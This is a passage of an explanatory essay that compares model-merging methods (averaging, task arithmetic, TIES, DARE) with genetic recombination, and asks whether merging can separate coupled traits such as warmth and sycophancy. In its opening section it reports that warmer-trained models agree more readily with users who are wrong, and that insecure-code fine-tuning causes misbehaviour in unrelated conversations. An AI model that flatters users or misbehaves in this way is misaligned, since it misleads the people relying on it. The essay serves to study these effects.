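# Can model merging separate AI traits that go together? Weight interpolation compared with genetic recombination

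## How do geneticists tell a shared cause from a shared history?

Traits, or behavioural tendencies, are coupled in an AI model when changing one also changes another. Language models trained to sound warmer become more sycophantic, meaning that they agree more readily with a user who is wrong. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. Each case has two possible explanations. The same weights or internal components may help produce both traits (a shared mechanism), in which case it is hard to change one without changing the other. Or the same data or training run may have given the model both traits, but through different components (a shared training history), in which case it should be possible, at least in principle, to keep one and drop the other.

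Model merging, which builds one model from the weights of several, might help tell these explanations apart. The idea comes from genetics, where the same question arises about organisms. Plants with long stamens may also have long petals because one gene lengthens both, or because they happen to have inherited a separate gene for each. One way to find out is to let sexual reproduction reshuffle the genes for some generations and then check whether the two traits still go together.

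### Two reasons why inherited traits go together

A gene is a stretch of DNA that influences how an organism develops or works, usually because it carries the instructions for a protein. A locus is a position in the genome that offspring can inherit separately from other positions. Individuals often differ in the DNA they carry at a locus, and these alternative versions are called variants, or alleles. Most plants and animals have two copies of each locus, one from each parent, and put only one into each egg, sperm or pollen grain. Recombination happens at this stage. Different chromosomes are inherited independently of one another, and the two copies of a single chromosome also swap segments before they separate, so the offspring can receive combinations of variants that neither grandparent on that side had.

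Two traits are genetically correlated when their heritable parts vary together across a population. *Radish correlations and constraints* (Weitzman, 2002) gives the two usual causes, pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium. In pleiotropy, one locus affects both traits. *Pleiotropy or linkage?* (Chebib and Guillaume, 2021) explains that this can happen, for example, when an enzyme acts on more than one target or belongs to a chain of reactions with more than one end product. In linkage disequilibrium, variants at different places in the genome occur together more or less often than chance predicts.

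Linkage disequilibrium is a fact about a population's past. Suppose that a tall, dark-flowered population of some plant mixes with a short, pale-flowered one. Height and colour will go together among the descendants for a while, even if no gene affects both. Migration of this kind is one source, and Chebib and Guillaume also list chance drift, mating between similar individuals, and physical closeness on a chromosome. Selection can do it too, by favouring some combinations of variants over others. (The name is unfortunate. "Linkage" on its own means that two loci sit close together on a chromosome. Loci on different chromosomes have no linkage and can still be in linkage disequilibrium.)

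### How fast recombination removes an association

The two causes respond differently to recombination. Recombination cannot separate the effects of a single pleiotropic locus on different traits, but it gradually breaks down an association between two loci, at a rate that is simple to calculate.

Take one locus with variants A and a, and another with variants B and b. Let p_A be the share of eggs and pollen grains in the population that carry A, p_B the share that carry B, and p_AB the share that carry both. If A and B met only by chance, p_AB would equal p_A × p_B. The linkage disequilibrium D is the excess over that:

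D = p_AB − p_A × p_B

Now let c be the recombination rate, the chance that an egg or pollen grain takes its two loci from different parental copies. With probability 1 − c the pair stays as it was, and then it is an A-and-B pair with probability p_AB. With probability c the two loci come from different copies. If mating is random those copies are independent of each other, so the probability of getting A and B is just p_A × p_B. The new value of p_AB is therefore (1 − c) × p_AB + c × p_A × p_B, and subtracting p_A × p_B leaves (1 − c) × D. Each generation multiplies the association by the same factor, which gives, after t generations,

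D_t = (1 − c)^t × D_0

The law assumes a large population, random mating, and no selection to change how common the variants are. The rate c runs from 0, for loci that never separate, to 0.5, for loci on different chromosomes. These are the shares of the original association that remain:

| Recombination rate c | After 2 generations | After 9 generations | After 15 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
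| 0.5 (unlinked) | 25% | 0.2% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 39% | 21% |
| 0.01 (tightly linked) | 98% | 91% | 86% |
| 0.001 | 99.8% | 99.1% | 98.5% |

Nine generations of recombination remove nearly all of the association between unlinked loci but very little of it between tightly linked ones. Two generations leave a quarter of the association between unlinked loci and most of it between linked ones.

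*Detection of multiple quantitative trait loci and their pleiotropic effects* (Nagamine, Pong-Wong and colleagues, 2009) uses the law to set a cut-off. The team studied a pig population that breeders had kept closed for at least 15 generations. If variants at two loci with c = 0.01, each affecting a different measurement of back fat, had been perfectly correlated at the start, their correlation would have dropped to 0.86 by the time of sampling. For one region of chromosome 4, the team estimated how strongly each inherited copy affected the two measurements. The effects correlated at 0.90 for copies from the father and 0.94 for copies from the mother. Both correlations are above the 0.86 cut-off, so the team inferred a single pleiotropic locus. They concede that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since two loci with a smaller c would also pass it.

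### Nine generations of wild radish

Jeffrey Conner ran the breeding test on a natural population of wild radish and reported it in *Genetic mechanisms of floral trait correlations in a natural population* (2002). Wild radish suits the test because the plants must cross with one another to set seed, so every generation is a round of recombination. Conner bred the plants at random for nine generations and measured six floral traits. The correlations among the traits had not changed, and he concluded that pleiotropy produces them.

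*Rapid Independent Trait Evolution despite a Strong Pleiotropic Genetic Correlation* (Conner, Karoly and colleagues, 2011) describes the experiment's two replicate populations. Each had an effective size of about 600, large enough to keep chance from creating many new associations. The experimenters enforced random mating and relaxed selection, so that no pollinator could favour one kind of flower over another.

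The second precaution mattered most for one pair of traits: the filament (the stalk that holds up the pollen-bearing anther) and the corolla tube (the narrow base of the flower). An earlier study of 1,133 offspring estimated their genetic correlation at 0.85, with a standard error of 0.06. Sweat bees, the plant's most common pollinators in the upper Midwest, remove most pollen when the anthers sit at a middling position relative to the opening of the tube, which favours plants whose filaments and tubes match in length. This selection could well have built up linkage disequilibrium between "long filament" variants and "long tube" variants, so the correlation could have come from a shared history, but Conner found no evidence that it did. If the correlation had depended on associations between unlinked loci, 0.2% of those associations would have remained. A small contribution from linkage disequilibrium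 would be harder to rule out because the standard errors in work like this are large.

Traits with a pleiotropic correlation need not always move together. In the 2011 study, Conner and colleagues used artificial selection to try to make filament and tube lengths change in opposite directions. From 477 plants they set up six lines: two bred from the plants whose anthers stuck out furthest, two bred from those whose anthers sat deepest, and two controls mated at random. After eight or nine generations and 4,970 measured plants, the high and low lines differed by 3.4 standard deviations in one replicate and 5.8 in the other. Filaments had lengthened while tubes shortened, or the reverse. Yet the genetic correlation between the two was still between 0.81 and 0.91 within each of the six lines.

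Selection shifted the traits' average values but did not change the correlation between them. The correlation still slowed their evolution. The paper estimates that the traits would have evolved about five times faster with no genetic covariance. As the most likely explanation, it suggests that some loci affect only the filament or only the tube, in addition to the pleiotropic loci that affect both. Because the correlation is 0.85 rather than 1, selection can still act on the variation the two traits don't share.

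### When selection joins in

In white campion (*Silene latifolia*), artificial selection broke the correlation itself. Each plant of this species is either male or female, and brothers and sisters have flowers of similar size. Delph, Steven and colleagues (2011) tried to weaken this resemblance in *Elimination of a genetic correlation between the sexes via artificial correlational selection*. *Breaking Genetic Correlations*, an Oxford University Press textbook exercise on the study, describes three selected lines and three control lines. Because no single plant can show both male and female flower size, the researchers selected whole families, using the average width of the calyx (the outer cup of the flower) in each family's sons and in its daughters.

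In two of the three selected lines, the correlation fell sharply in fewer than five generations. To check whether the fall had consequences, the team selected for smaller flowers in females only, in a control line where the correlation was still close to 1 and in a selected line where it was close to 0. The males of the selected line changed significantly less than those of the control line. *Rapid reversal of a potentially constraining genetic covariance* (Steven, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) reports that a covariance between a leaf trait and a flower trait reversed quickly in the same species.

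The cause of the correlation is less clear in the campion than in the radish. Breeding can abolish the campion's strong correlation in five generations, so it is not a fixed property of how the plant develops. But selection can both separate variants that had only been inherited together and make variants that affect only one sex more common. The second effect would weaken the correlation even if pleiotropy had produced most of it. The correlation persisted in the third line, but that doesn't settle the cause either.

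Selection can also work in the opposite direction, building a correlation through recombination. Dudycha, Snoke-Smith and Alía (2012) interpret their study of water fleas this way in *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria*. *Daphnia* mostly reproduce by cloning, and how often they have sex varies from lake to lake. The team took 600 females from each of four Michigan lakes, two where sex is frequent and two where it is rarer, and let each female found a clone. They measured body size at maturity, kept the ten largest and ten smallest clones per lake (79 in all, since one was missing), and tested which other traits differed between the large and small clones.

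The design is clever because the possible causes lead to different predictions:

- If pleiotropy ties the other traits to body size, the history of sex should make no difference.
- If chance associations between linked loci do it, recombination will have worn them down in the lakes with frequent sex, and the other traits should differ less there.
- If selection favours certain combinations, and sex keeps producing new clones that have them, the other traits should differ more in the lakes with frequent sex.

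Number of offspring, adult growth rate and body length at the fourth clutch all showed the third pattern. In the two lakes with frequent sex, large clones produced about 49 and 52 offspring over four clutches, while small clones produced 20 and 26. In the lakes with rarer sex, large clones produced 28 and 40, while small clones produced 17 and 28. Age at maturity did not show this pattern.

This evidence is limited because the study sampled only two lakes of each kind. In the lakes with frequent sex, the large and small clones also differed more in size at maturity itself (by 0.33 and 0.35 mm, against 0.25 and 0.11 mm in the other lakes), which may explain some of the extra difference in the other traits. Dudycha and colleagues note that they could not measure how strong the correlations were because they had discarded the middle-sized clones. They also allow that pleiotropy may produce a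 shared baseline of correlation, to which selection adds.

Still, the reasoning behind the third prediction holds whatever explains the water flea results, and it shows a limit of the breeding test. If selection rebuilds an association in every generation, the correlation will survive any amount of recombination and look exactly like pleiotropy. Conner had to mate his radishes at random for this reason.

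### Shuffling the variants on a computer

*The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* (do O and Whitlock, 2023) reports simulations of populations of 1,000 individuals with four traits and twenty genes. Four of the genes each set the size of an effect, and the other sixteen set how much each of those four contributed to each trait. Every ten generations the environment changed, shifting the best values of the traits. In one condition all four values rose or fell together, and in another each changed independently. Each condition included 500 populations, simulated for 5,000 generations.

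To find out why the traits covaried, they took all the individuals alive at a given moment and dealt out the variants at random among them. Afterwards each variant was exactly as common as before, but it had lost any tendency to turn up with particular variants at other loci. The authors attribute the covariance that remains after this to pleiotropy. Subtracting it from the original covariance gives the part due to linkage disequilibrium:

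covariance from linkage disequilibrium = total covariance − covariance after shuffling

They repeated the procedure at 50 points in time in every population. Where the best trait values had moved together, the traits covaried far more strongly (about 16 times as much in populations that reproduced sexually), and most of the covariance remained after the shuffle. The part due to linkage disequilibrium was small and negative, so history had slightly reduced the covariance from the shared cause. A test that looks only for correlations that vanish after shuffling would miss this.

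Unlike breeding, the computer shuffle separates neighbouring loci as easily as distant ones, and in one step, because the programmer knows where every locus is. But in this model the effect of one gene depends on others, since contributions multiply effect sizes, so shuffling the variants also changes which other variants each one is combined with. The remaining covariance is therefore what the variants produce in random combinations, which may differ somewhat from what they produced in their original ones.

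### Colocalization

Human geneticists cannot breed people at random for nine generations, so they rely on recombination that has already happened. In a genome-wide association study, they test many variants in many people for a statistical association with a trait. When two traits are associated with the same stretch of the genome, they use colocalization analysis to assess whether a single variant could account for both associations or whether two neighbouring variants fit the data better.

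The method works to the extent that past recombination has separated neighbouring variants. If two variants nearly always occur in the same people, the data will look much the same under either explanation. Chebib and Guillaume confirmed in simulations that association studies produce more false positives when loci that each affect one trait are more tightly linked. They are therefore wary of published counts of pleiotropic genes. One study arrived at 44% by assigning each variant to the nearest gene, or to both neighbouring genes when it lay between two. Another arrived at 81% but could not rule out linkage disequilibrium as the reason.

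### What the breeding test needs, and what it can't exclude

A breeding test can only detect causes that vary among the parents. If every plant in the population carries the same variant at a pleiotropic locus, that locus contributes nothing to the correlation, and shuffling identical copies has no observable effect. Likewise, Dudycha and colleagues note that selecting on one trait will produce no response in the other where the pleiotropic genes do not vary. A mechanism that all the parents share could therefore matter greatly to both traits and remain undetected.

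The test also requires separable loci. Recombination passes on each small stretch of DNA whole, from one parental copy or the other, so a variant's sequence stays the same when it moves. If reshuffling altered or blended the variants, a correlation between traits could disappear for reasons unrelated to how the traits were connected.

Finally, the shuffling has to be random and it has to go on for a while. Conner's objection to the usual way of mapping genes is that it relies on only one or two episodes of recombination, too few to distinguish moderate linkage disequilibrium from pleiotropy. Starting from a cross between two distinct lines makes matters worse. As Nagamine and colleagues note, the cross itself creates strong linkage disequilibrium, because everything that distinguishes one line from the other enters the population as a package. (Whether averaging the weights of neural networks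 meets any of these conditions is a separate question, and the answer isn't obvious.)

Even a well-run test cannot distinguish pleiotropy from extremely tight linkage. With c = 0.001, nine generations of random mating preserve 99% of an association, and no experiment on this scale could detect the missing 1%. Conner and colleagues therefore describe the cause of the filament and tube correlation as "pleiotropy or extremely tight linkage". Conner, Mills and colleagues (2014) use the same phrase in *Artificial selection on anther exsertion in wild radish, Raphanus raphanistrum*, after two further generations of selection. For many purposes the distinction hardly matters, because loci that almost never separate will constrain evolution much as a single locus would.

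Pleiotropy and tight linkage are not quite equivalent, though. Chebib and Guillaume simulated two traits that depended either on 120 pleiotropic loci or on 120 pairs of linked loci, with one locus in each pair for each trait. The linked loci maintained a lower genetic correlation even when recombination never separated a pair, and the gap widened as mutations became rarer. One mutation at a pleiotropic locus can shift both traits at once, whereas a linked pair needs a mutation at each locus, and selection then has to keep the matching mutations together. This difference builds up over thousands of generations of new mutation, so a breeder could not see it in nine generations of radishes.

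## How do merging methods combine the weights of several models?

Conner only had to choose which radishes would mate, because plants recombine their genes whenever they set seed. Anyone who wants to mix the traits of several models also has to choose a rule for combining their weights. The usual rules are simple arithmetic, but they can affect the same pair of traits quite differently.

### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

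A neural network passes its input, such as text encoded as numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. A large language model has billions of weights. Training adjusts them little by little to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are.

Developers usually train models in stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a general model, and fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps to improve its mathematics or make it sound friendlier. Fine-tuning changes the weights very little. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that most of the changes stay within 0.002.

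A LoRA adapter makes fine-tuning cheaper by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Suppose that a layer's weights form a table W with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. The adapter adds the product of a 4,000 × 8 table and an 8 × 4,000 table, which has the same shape as W but only 64,000 numbers to train. Since the product is just another set of weight changes, the methods below apply to it too. (The average of two adapters means the average of their products. Averaging the small tables separately and then multiplying gives something else.)

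### Interpolation and the need for a common starting model

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. Linear interpolation between two parent models, θ₁ and θ₂, sets each weight of the merged model to a point between the parents' values:

θ(α) = (1 − α) × θ₁ + α × θ₂

With α = 0.5 this is a plain average.

A merged model may not work even if the original models do. For example, a small network might have one hidden unit that responds to the word "not" and another that responds to question marks. A second network, trained from scratch on the same data, may well learn the same two detectors in the opposite order. Both networks compute the same thing, but averaging their weights produces two identical units, each half-sensitive to both signals, so the merged network can't distinguish the two signals. In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026)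 note that a simple network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L possible orderings of its units that all compute the same thing.

Two models fine-tuned from one pre-trained model mostly avoid this problem, because the unit that detected "not" before fine-tuning usually still does in both models afterwards. Most merging methods therefore require parents with the same architecture and the same starting model. Researchers have also developed ways to match the hidden units of independently trained networks before averaging their weights.

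The technical name for what the parents need is linear mode connectivity. Two models have it if the loss stays low all the way along the straight line between them. Song and Zheng define the loss barrier as the worst loss on the line minus the loss of the worse parent:

barrier = max over α of Loss(θ(α)) − max(Loss(θ₁), Loss(θ₂))

A barrier at or near zero means linear mode connectivity. Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape and say that such models lie in the same basin. Song and Zheng also give a bound that shows why closeness helps. If K limits how sharply the loss can curve, then

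Loss(average) − mean of the parents' losses ≤ (K/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the parents. Halving the distance cuts the worst possible damage to a quarter. Parents that are far apart may still merge well, but the bound no longer promises it.

I would not rely heavily on a low barrier as evidence about traits, because the loss is an average over a set of test inputs. A merged model can have a very low loss on general text yet no longer have a habit that such text rarely brings out.

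Song and Zheng cite Lubana and colleagues (2023), who found that a straight line of low loss between two models' weights implies that the models compute their answers in similar ways. Parents that merge easily may therefore share most of their mechanisms. This would limit merging as a test, because a breeding test misses mechanisms that both parents share.

### Model soups

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues had no interest in separating traits. Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and throw the rest away. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) proposed averaging the versions instead. A uniform soup averages all k of them:

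θ_soup = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_k) / k

A greedy soup starts with the version that scores best on held-out data, then tries adding the others to the average, from highest-scoring to lowest. It keeps each one only if the averaged model's score does not drop.

The team fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images with text, 72 times on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. The best single version classified 80.38% of images correctly, the uniform soup 79.97% and the greedy soup 81.03%. On five test sets with unusual images, such as sketches, both soups beat the best single version by about three points. A greedy soup of larger models reached 90.94% on ImageNet, just above the previous record of 90.88%. A soup takes no more computation to run than one model, whereas combining the outputs of k models requires running all k.

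### Task arithmetic

Soup ingredients all learn the same task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, wanted to add and remove different abilities, so they worked with the changes made by fine-tuning. A task vector τ is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights of the starting model:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_start

They tried three operations, with a scaling factor λ chosen on held-out data:

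- Addition: θ_new = θ_start + λ × (τ_A + τ_B)
- Negation: θ_new = θ_start − λ × τ
- Analogy: θ_new = θ_start + λ × (τ_C + τ_B − τ_A), for tasks where A is to B as C is to D and the aim is to do D

Averaging is a special case of adding task vectors. The average of n models fine-tuned from the same starting weights, θ_start, equals θ_start plus 1/n times the sum of their task vectors, so each model contributes only 1/n of the change that fine-tuning made to its weights.

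Adding the task vectors of two image-classification models kept, on average, 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy. Adding all eight kept 91.2%. Analogy gave smaller gains. One test classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp examples. It started with the task vector for Amazon sentiment, added the vector for unlabelled Yelp text and subtracted the vector for unlabelled Amazon text. For a mid-sized language model, this raised accuracy from 92.3% with Amazon training alone to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% for training on labelled Yelp data.

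The negation result is the most relevant to traits. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on highly toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting that task vector from the original model reduced its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither number. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead left 1.8% of outputs toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2.

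So weight arithmetic can weaken an unwanted trait without ruining the model. But perplexity is a coarse check, and a model could keep a good score while becoming, say, less willing to discuss certain subjects. We can't tell from this experiment whether any other trait changed along with toxicity.

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to orthogonal (at right angles), and speculated that this is why they interfere so little when added. Vectors for similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition, were more alike. Orthogonality alone does not guarantee weight disentanglement, in which adding a task vector changes behaviour only on that task's inputs.

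### TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, set out to reduce the interference that remains. They identified two ways in which averaging damages a merge. A weight change that matters to one parent shrinks when the other parents barely moved that weight, and changes in opposite directions cancel. TIES handles this in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest entries, commonly the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
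2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and elect the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros.

The result, multiplied by λ, goes on top of the starting model. Here is the calculation for two task vectors with three weights each, keeping the two largest entries of each vector:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
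| Task vector B | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| A after trimming | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Sum of the trimmed changes | 1.4 | −0.3 | 0 |
| TIES result | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Plain average of A and B | 0.7 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

The methods agree on weight 1, where both parents moved the same way. On weight 2, averaging leaves a small compromise that suits neither parent, while TIES takes B's change in full and discards A's. In effect TIES holds a vote on each weight, with larger changes counting for more, and the losing side contributes nothing. With two parents, the larger change simply wins. (A and B are fairly close to orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.17, and still conflict on weight 2.)

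Yadav and colleagues found that flipping the signs of the largest 20% or 30% of weight changes severely reduced performance, while flipping the rest had little effect. When they merged seven fine-tuned versions of the language model T5-large, the average score was 76.9 with TIES and 73.3 with task arithmetic, compared with 88.8 for the separate fine-tuned models. For pairs of tasks, TIES and task arithmetic lost almost no performance, while simple averaging lost about 10%.

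### DARE

Yu and colleagues also thin out the task vectors, but at random. DARE, short for "drop and rescale", sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p. A change τ therefore becomes τ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and otherwise disappears, and its expected value is

(1 − p) × τ/(1 − p) + p × 0 = τ

Because a layer mostly adds up weights multiplied by inputs, its expected output stays the same too.

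Any single draw still adds noise, with a variance of τ² × p/(1 − p) for each change, or 9τ² when p = 0.9 and 99τ² when p = 0.99. In a wide layer, thousands of these errors largely cancel, which probably helps explain why larger models tolerate a higher p. Yu and colleagues could usually drop 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of performance. Without the rescaling, dropping just 30% or 40% noticeably harmed performance. DARE also failed on models with further pre-training, whose weights had moved by around 0.03.

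The original purpose was to merge models with less interference by setting some of each task vector's entries to zero before applying another method, such as task arithmetic or TIES. One such merge, with 7 billion parameters, ranked first among models of its size on a public leaderboard. But according to the paper, simple averaging already gives satisfactory results for models that generate text.

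### How the methods compare now

The newer methods do not reliably beat the old ones. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) collected 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They merged random subsets of each model's versions and tested the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks. The table gives the average change in accuracy relative to the starting model, in percentage points.

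| Method | 2 models merged | 4 models merged | 12 models merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −5.36 |

Model Stock averages the parent models' weights, then moves the result back towards the starting model. TSV-Merge and Iso-C modify the main directions of the combined weight changes, while Subspace Boosting strengthens the weaker directions. Adding Subspace Boosting to task arithmetic made little difference to performance with 12 models but lowered the score by 4.5 points with two.

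Task arithmetic performed best, but in an unusual form. The software Hitit and colleagues used divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of models, which at λ = 1 gives exactly a uniform average of the parents. When they turned the division off, accuracy fell quickly as λ increased. They suggest that averaging works because the task vectors are nearly orthogonal and shrink when averaged, so the merged model stays close to its starting point.

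Hitit and colleagues ran TIES with λ = 0.1 because higher values reduced accuracy. This setting also keeps the merged model close to the base model. Their result is compatible with that of Yadav and colleagues, who tested merged models on the tasks their parents had learned. Hitit and colleagues measured general ability, and a model can gain a point on that measure while losing much of what made each parent distinctive. When they merged specialists in mathematics and medicine, the joint model did nearly as well in each field as merges of specialists in that field alone. They did not test DARE.

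The study also did not test most of the traits that matter here. The Llama 3.2 parents included one model fine-tuned for safety and another altered to remove refusals, but none of the 16 benchmarks measures refusal. Song and Zheng note that there is still no complete theory for predicting which capabilities survive a merge.

### Two traits in one task vector

Suppose fine-tuning has made a model both warmer and more sycophantic, so one task vector contains both changes. As a toy case, let that vector be A from the TIES example, and suppose warmth depends only on weight 1 and sycophancy only on weight 2. B is the task vector of a second model fine-tuned from the same starting point.

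| Operation | Warmth | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| A unchanged | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A scaled by 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| A trimmed to its largest entry | 0.9 | 0 |
| A after DARE, averaged over many draws | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A averaged with B | 0.7 | −0.15 |
| A merged with B by TIES | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| A plus B | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| A minus B | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Scaling a vector multiplies all its entries by the same factor, but the traits it affects need not change in proportion. If sycophancy appears only above some threshold, for example, halving the vector could remove it and leave much of the warmth. An experimenter who saw only the behaviour might then think that the merge had separated two mechanisms.

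Trimming favours whichever trait depends on larger weight changes. DARE drops changes at random regardless of size, although a single draw can remove a trait that depends on very few weights. The result of sign election depends on the other parent. Here, B's larger, opposite change overrides A's on the weight for sycophancy, while both changes have the same sign on the weight for warmth. A different B could reverse this outcome.

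Adding or subtracting a second vector can shift the ratio between the two traits in either direction, if the second vector affects them in a different proportion from the first. Adding another copy of the first vector would only scale both traits.

If both traits depended only on weight 1, and in the same way, the two columns would be identical and no operation in the table could separate the traits. Partial sharing is harder to recognise. If warmth depends on weight 1 and sycophancy on the sum of weights 1 and 2, A scores 0.9 for warmth and 1.3 for sycophancy, while A minus B scores 0.4 and 1.5. Warmth falls and sycophancy rises, even though both traits use weight 1. Filament and tube lengths diverged in much the same way in the selected radishes.

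## Does averaging weights shuffle traits as recombination does?

Plain averaging does not shuffle traits. It mixes all of the parents' weights in the same proportion, so under simple assumptions it leaves a correlation between two traits unchanged, whatever caused it. Crossover copies each weight or block of weights whole from one parent or the other. This does shuffle traits, though slowly when a trait depends on many weights. The difference is easy to miss because researchers often describe merging in breeding terms and call an average "crossover".

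### Merging described as breeding

*Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares repeated merging to wheat breeding, and merging very similar models to inbreeding. It defines model kinship as the similarity between two models' task vectors, measured for instance by correlating them weight by weight, and uses it to decide which models to merge. Among public merges of models based on Mistral-7B, the merged model's average score differed less from its parents' when the parents were more similar (a correlation of −0.59, p = 0.023). Kinship predicted less well whether the score would rise or fall.

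Most of the other comparisons come from evolutionary merging, in which a program generates many candidate merges, scores each on a test and builds new candidates from the best. Song and Zheng describe how researchers merged a Japanese model with one specialised in mathematics. The merged model scored highest on a test of mathematical reasoning in Japanese, which neither parent could do. The search varied the mixing weights and the order in which the merged model ran layers from the two parents.

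These projects differ in what they treat as a gene. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that combines 19 evolutionary algorithms with six merging methods. Its "genotype" is the list of settings for a merge, such as the mixing coefficients, so the program evolves these settings and leaves the original models unchanged. The "genomes" in *Darwin Family* (2026) are also merge settings, with a separate mixing ratio for each table of weights.

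Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, treat the weights as genes, but their crossover is linear interpolation with a single mixing coefficient for the whole model, set to favor the higher-scoring parent. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses "crossover" for a weighted sum of two task vectors, again with one coefficient per parent. Yun (2024), in *MeGA*, writes the interpolation formula for each weight separately, but the printed algorithm draws only one random coefficient per child.

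The loose vocabulary does no harm when the aim is a higher score, as it is for Zhang and colleagues, who report accuracy gains of up to 54.8% over their best starting model. But the vocabulary matters if someone uses merging as geneticists use breeding, to find out why two traits go together.

### Blending and particulate inheritance

In Darwin's day most biologists believed in blending inheritance, in which a child's traits are the average of its parents' traits. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that this was a problem for natural selection. A rare favourable variation would shrink by half at every cross with an ordinary mate and be negligible before selection could make it common.

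Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen (2024), in *Population genetics*, give the general calculation. Suppose a trait has variance σ² in a population, and parents pair at random. The sum of two independent parental values has variance 2σ², and halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so the children's variance is

2σ² / 4 = σ² / 2

Blending inheritance halves the variance in each generation, so after ten generations less than 0.1% remains and selection has almost no variation to act on. Rogers (2015), in *Rate of Adaptive Evolution under Blending Inheritance*, calculates that a population of N individuals would adapt 2N times more slowly under blending than under Mendelian inheritance.

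*Alfred Russel Wallace's Darwinian Opposition to Eugenics* recounts that Darwin conceded in the 1869 edition of the *Origin* that a single variation had very little chance of spreading. But he replied that useful variations often recur in many individuals. Blending does not dilute a trait that both parents have.

Mendel found a better answer by crossing red-flowered peas with white-flowered ones. The offspring all had red flowers, not pink. When he crossed those offspring with one another, a quarter of the next generation had white flowers. The variant for white had passed intact through a generation in which no plant showed it. Biologists call this particulate inheritance.

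According to *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, Ronald Fisher quickly realised that particulate inheritance avoids the loss of variability that had troubled Darwin. In 1918 he showed that it could also explain traits that appear to blend, such as height. If many genes each add a little height, a tall and a short parent will often have a child of middling height, even though the gene variants are unchanged. One such child is therefore weak evidence of whether inheritance is particulate or blending. Later generations are better evidence, because tall and short descendants can reappear if inheritance is particulate.

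### Why averaging is blending

Mendel's second cross also works as a test for models. Averaging the same two parents twice produces two identical children, and averaging those children with each other produces the same model again. Repeating this will never recover either parent's weights.

Suppose that warmth depends on one weight and sycophancy on another. Fine-tuning changed both weights by 1 in the first parent and neither in the second, so the parents are at (1, 1) and (0, 0). A plain average gives (0.5, 0.5), and other mixing proportions give points such as (0.3, 0.3), where the two changes are still equal. Separating the traits would require a model at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and neither point lies on the line between the parents. Crossover produces each a quarter of the time.

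In *Model Merging to Evolution*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if the mixing coefficients are non-negative and add up to one, the merged model stays inside the convex hull of its parents, which for two parents is the line between them. To get outside it, they add random noise to a merged model and move towards the versions that score best. They also count TIES among the methods that cannot leave the hull, which isn't quite right. TIES settles conflicts of sign weight by weight, so some weights can follow one parent and some the other, which makes it partly particulate. But the same parents always produce the same child, so TIES does not shuffle weights at random.

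In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) also equates averaging with blending and revives Jenkin's objection, because averaging dilutes an update that only one parent has. His formal proof covers averages of the models' outputs, and he says it applies to averages of weights only by analogy. In his tests on hard tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average of three specialists scored 0.41, no better than the best specialist alone. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the one trained for it scored 0.50. On easier tasks that the base model could already handle, averaging did not reduce performance.

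### What happens to a correlation

The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published result. Suppose two traits, X and Y, each have variance 1 across a large population of models and have correlation r. Assume that each trait is a linear function of a model's weights and that the parents of a merge are unrelated draws from this population.

If each child is the average of k parents, then

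Var(X) = Var(Y) = 1/k

Cov(X, Y) = r/k

correlation = (r/k) / (1/k) = r

Averaging makes the children more alike but doesn't change the correlation between X and Y. The same is true of unequal mixing proportions, as long as the same proportions apply to every weight. The derivation doesn't depend on whether X and Y use the same weights, so averaging can't be used to distinguish a shared mechanism from a shared training history.

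Now give each weight its own mixing coefficient m, drawn independently with mean 1/2 and variance V. Let X depend on one weight and Y on another. A child of two parents has X = m × X₁ + (1 − m) × X₂, and a similar formula with a different m for Y. This gives

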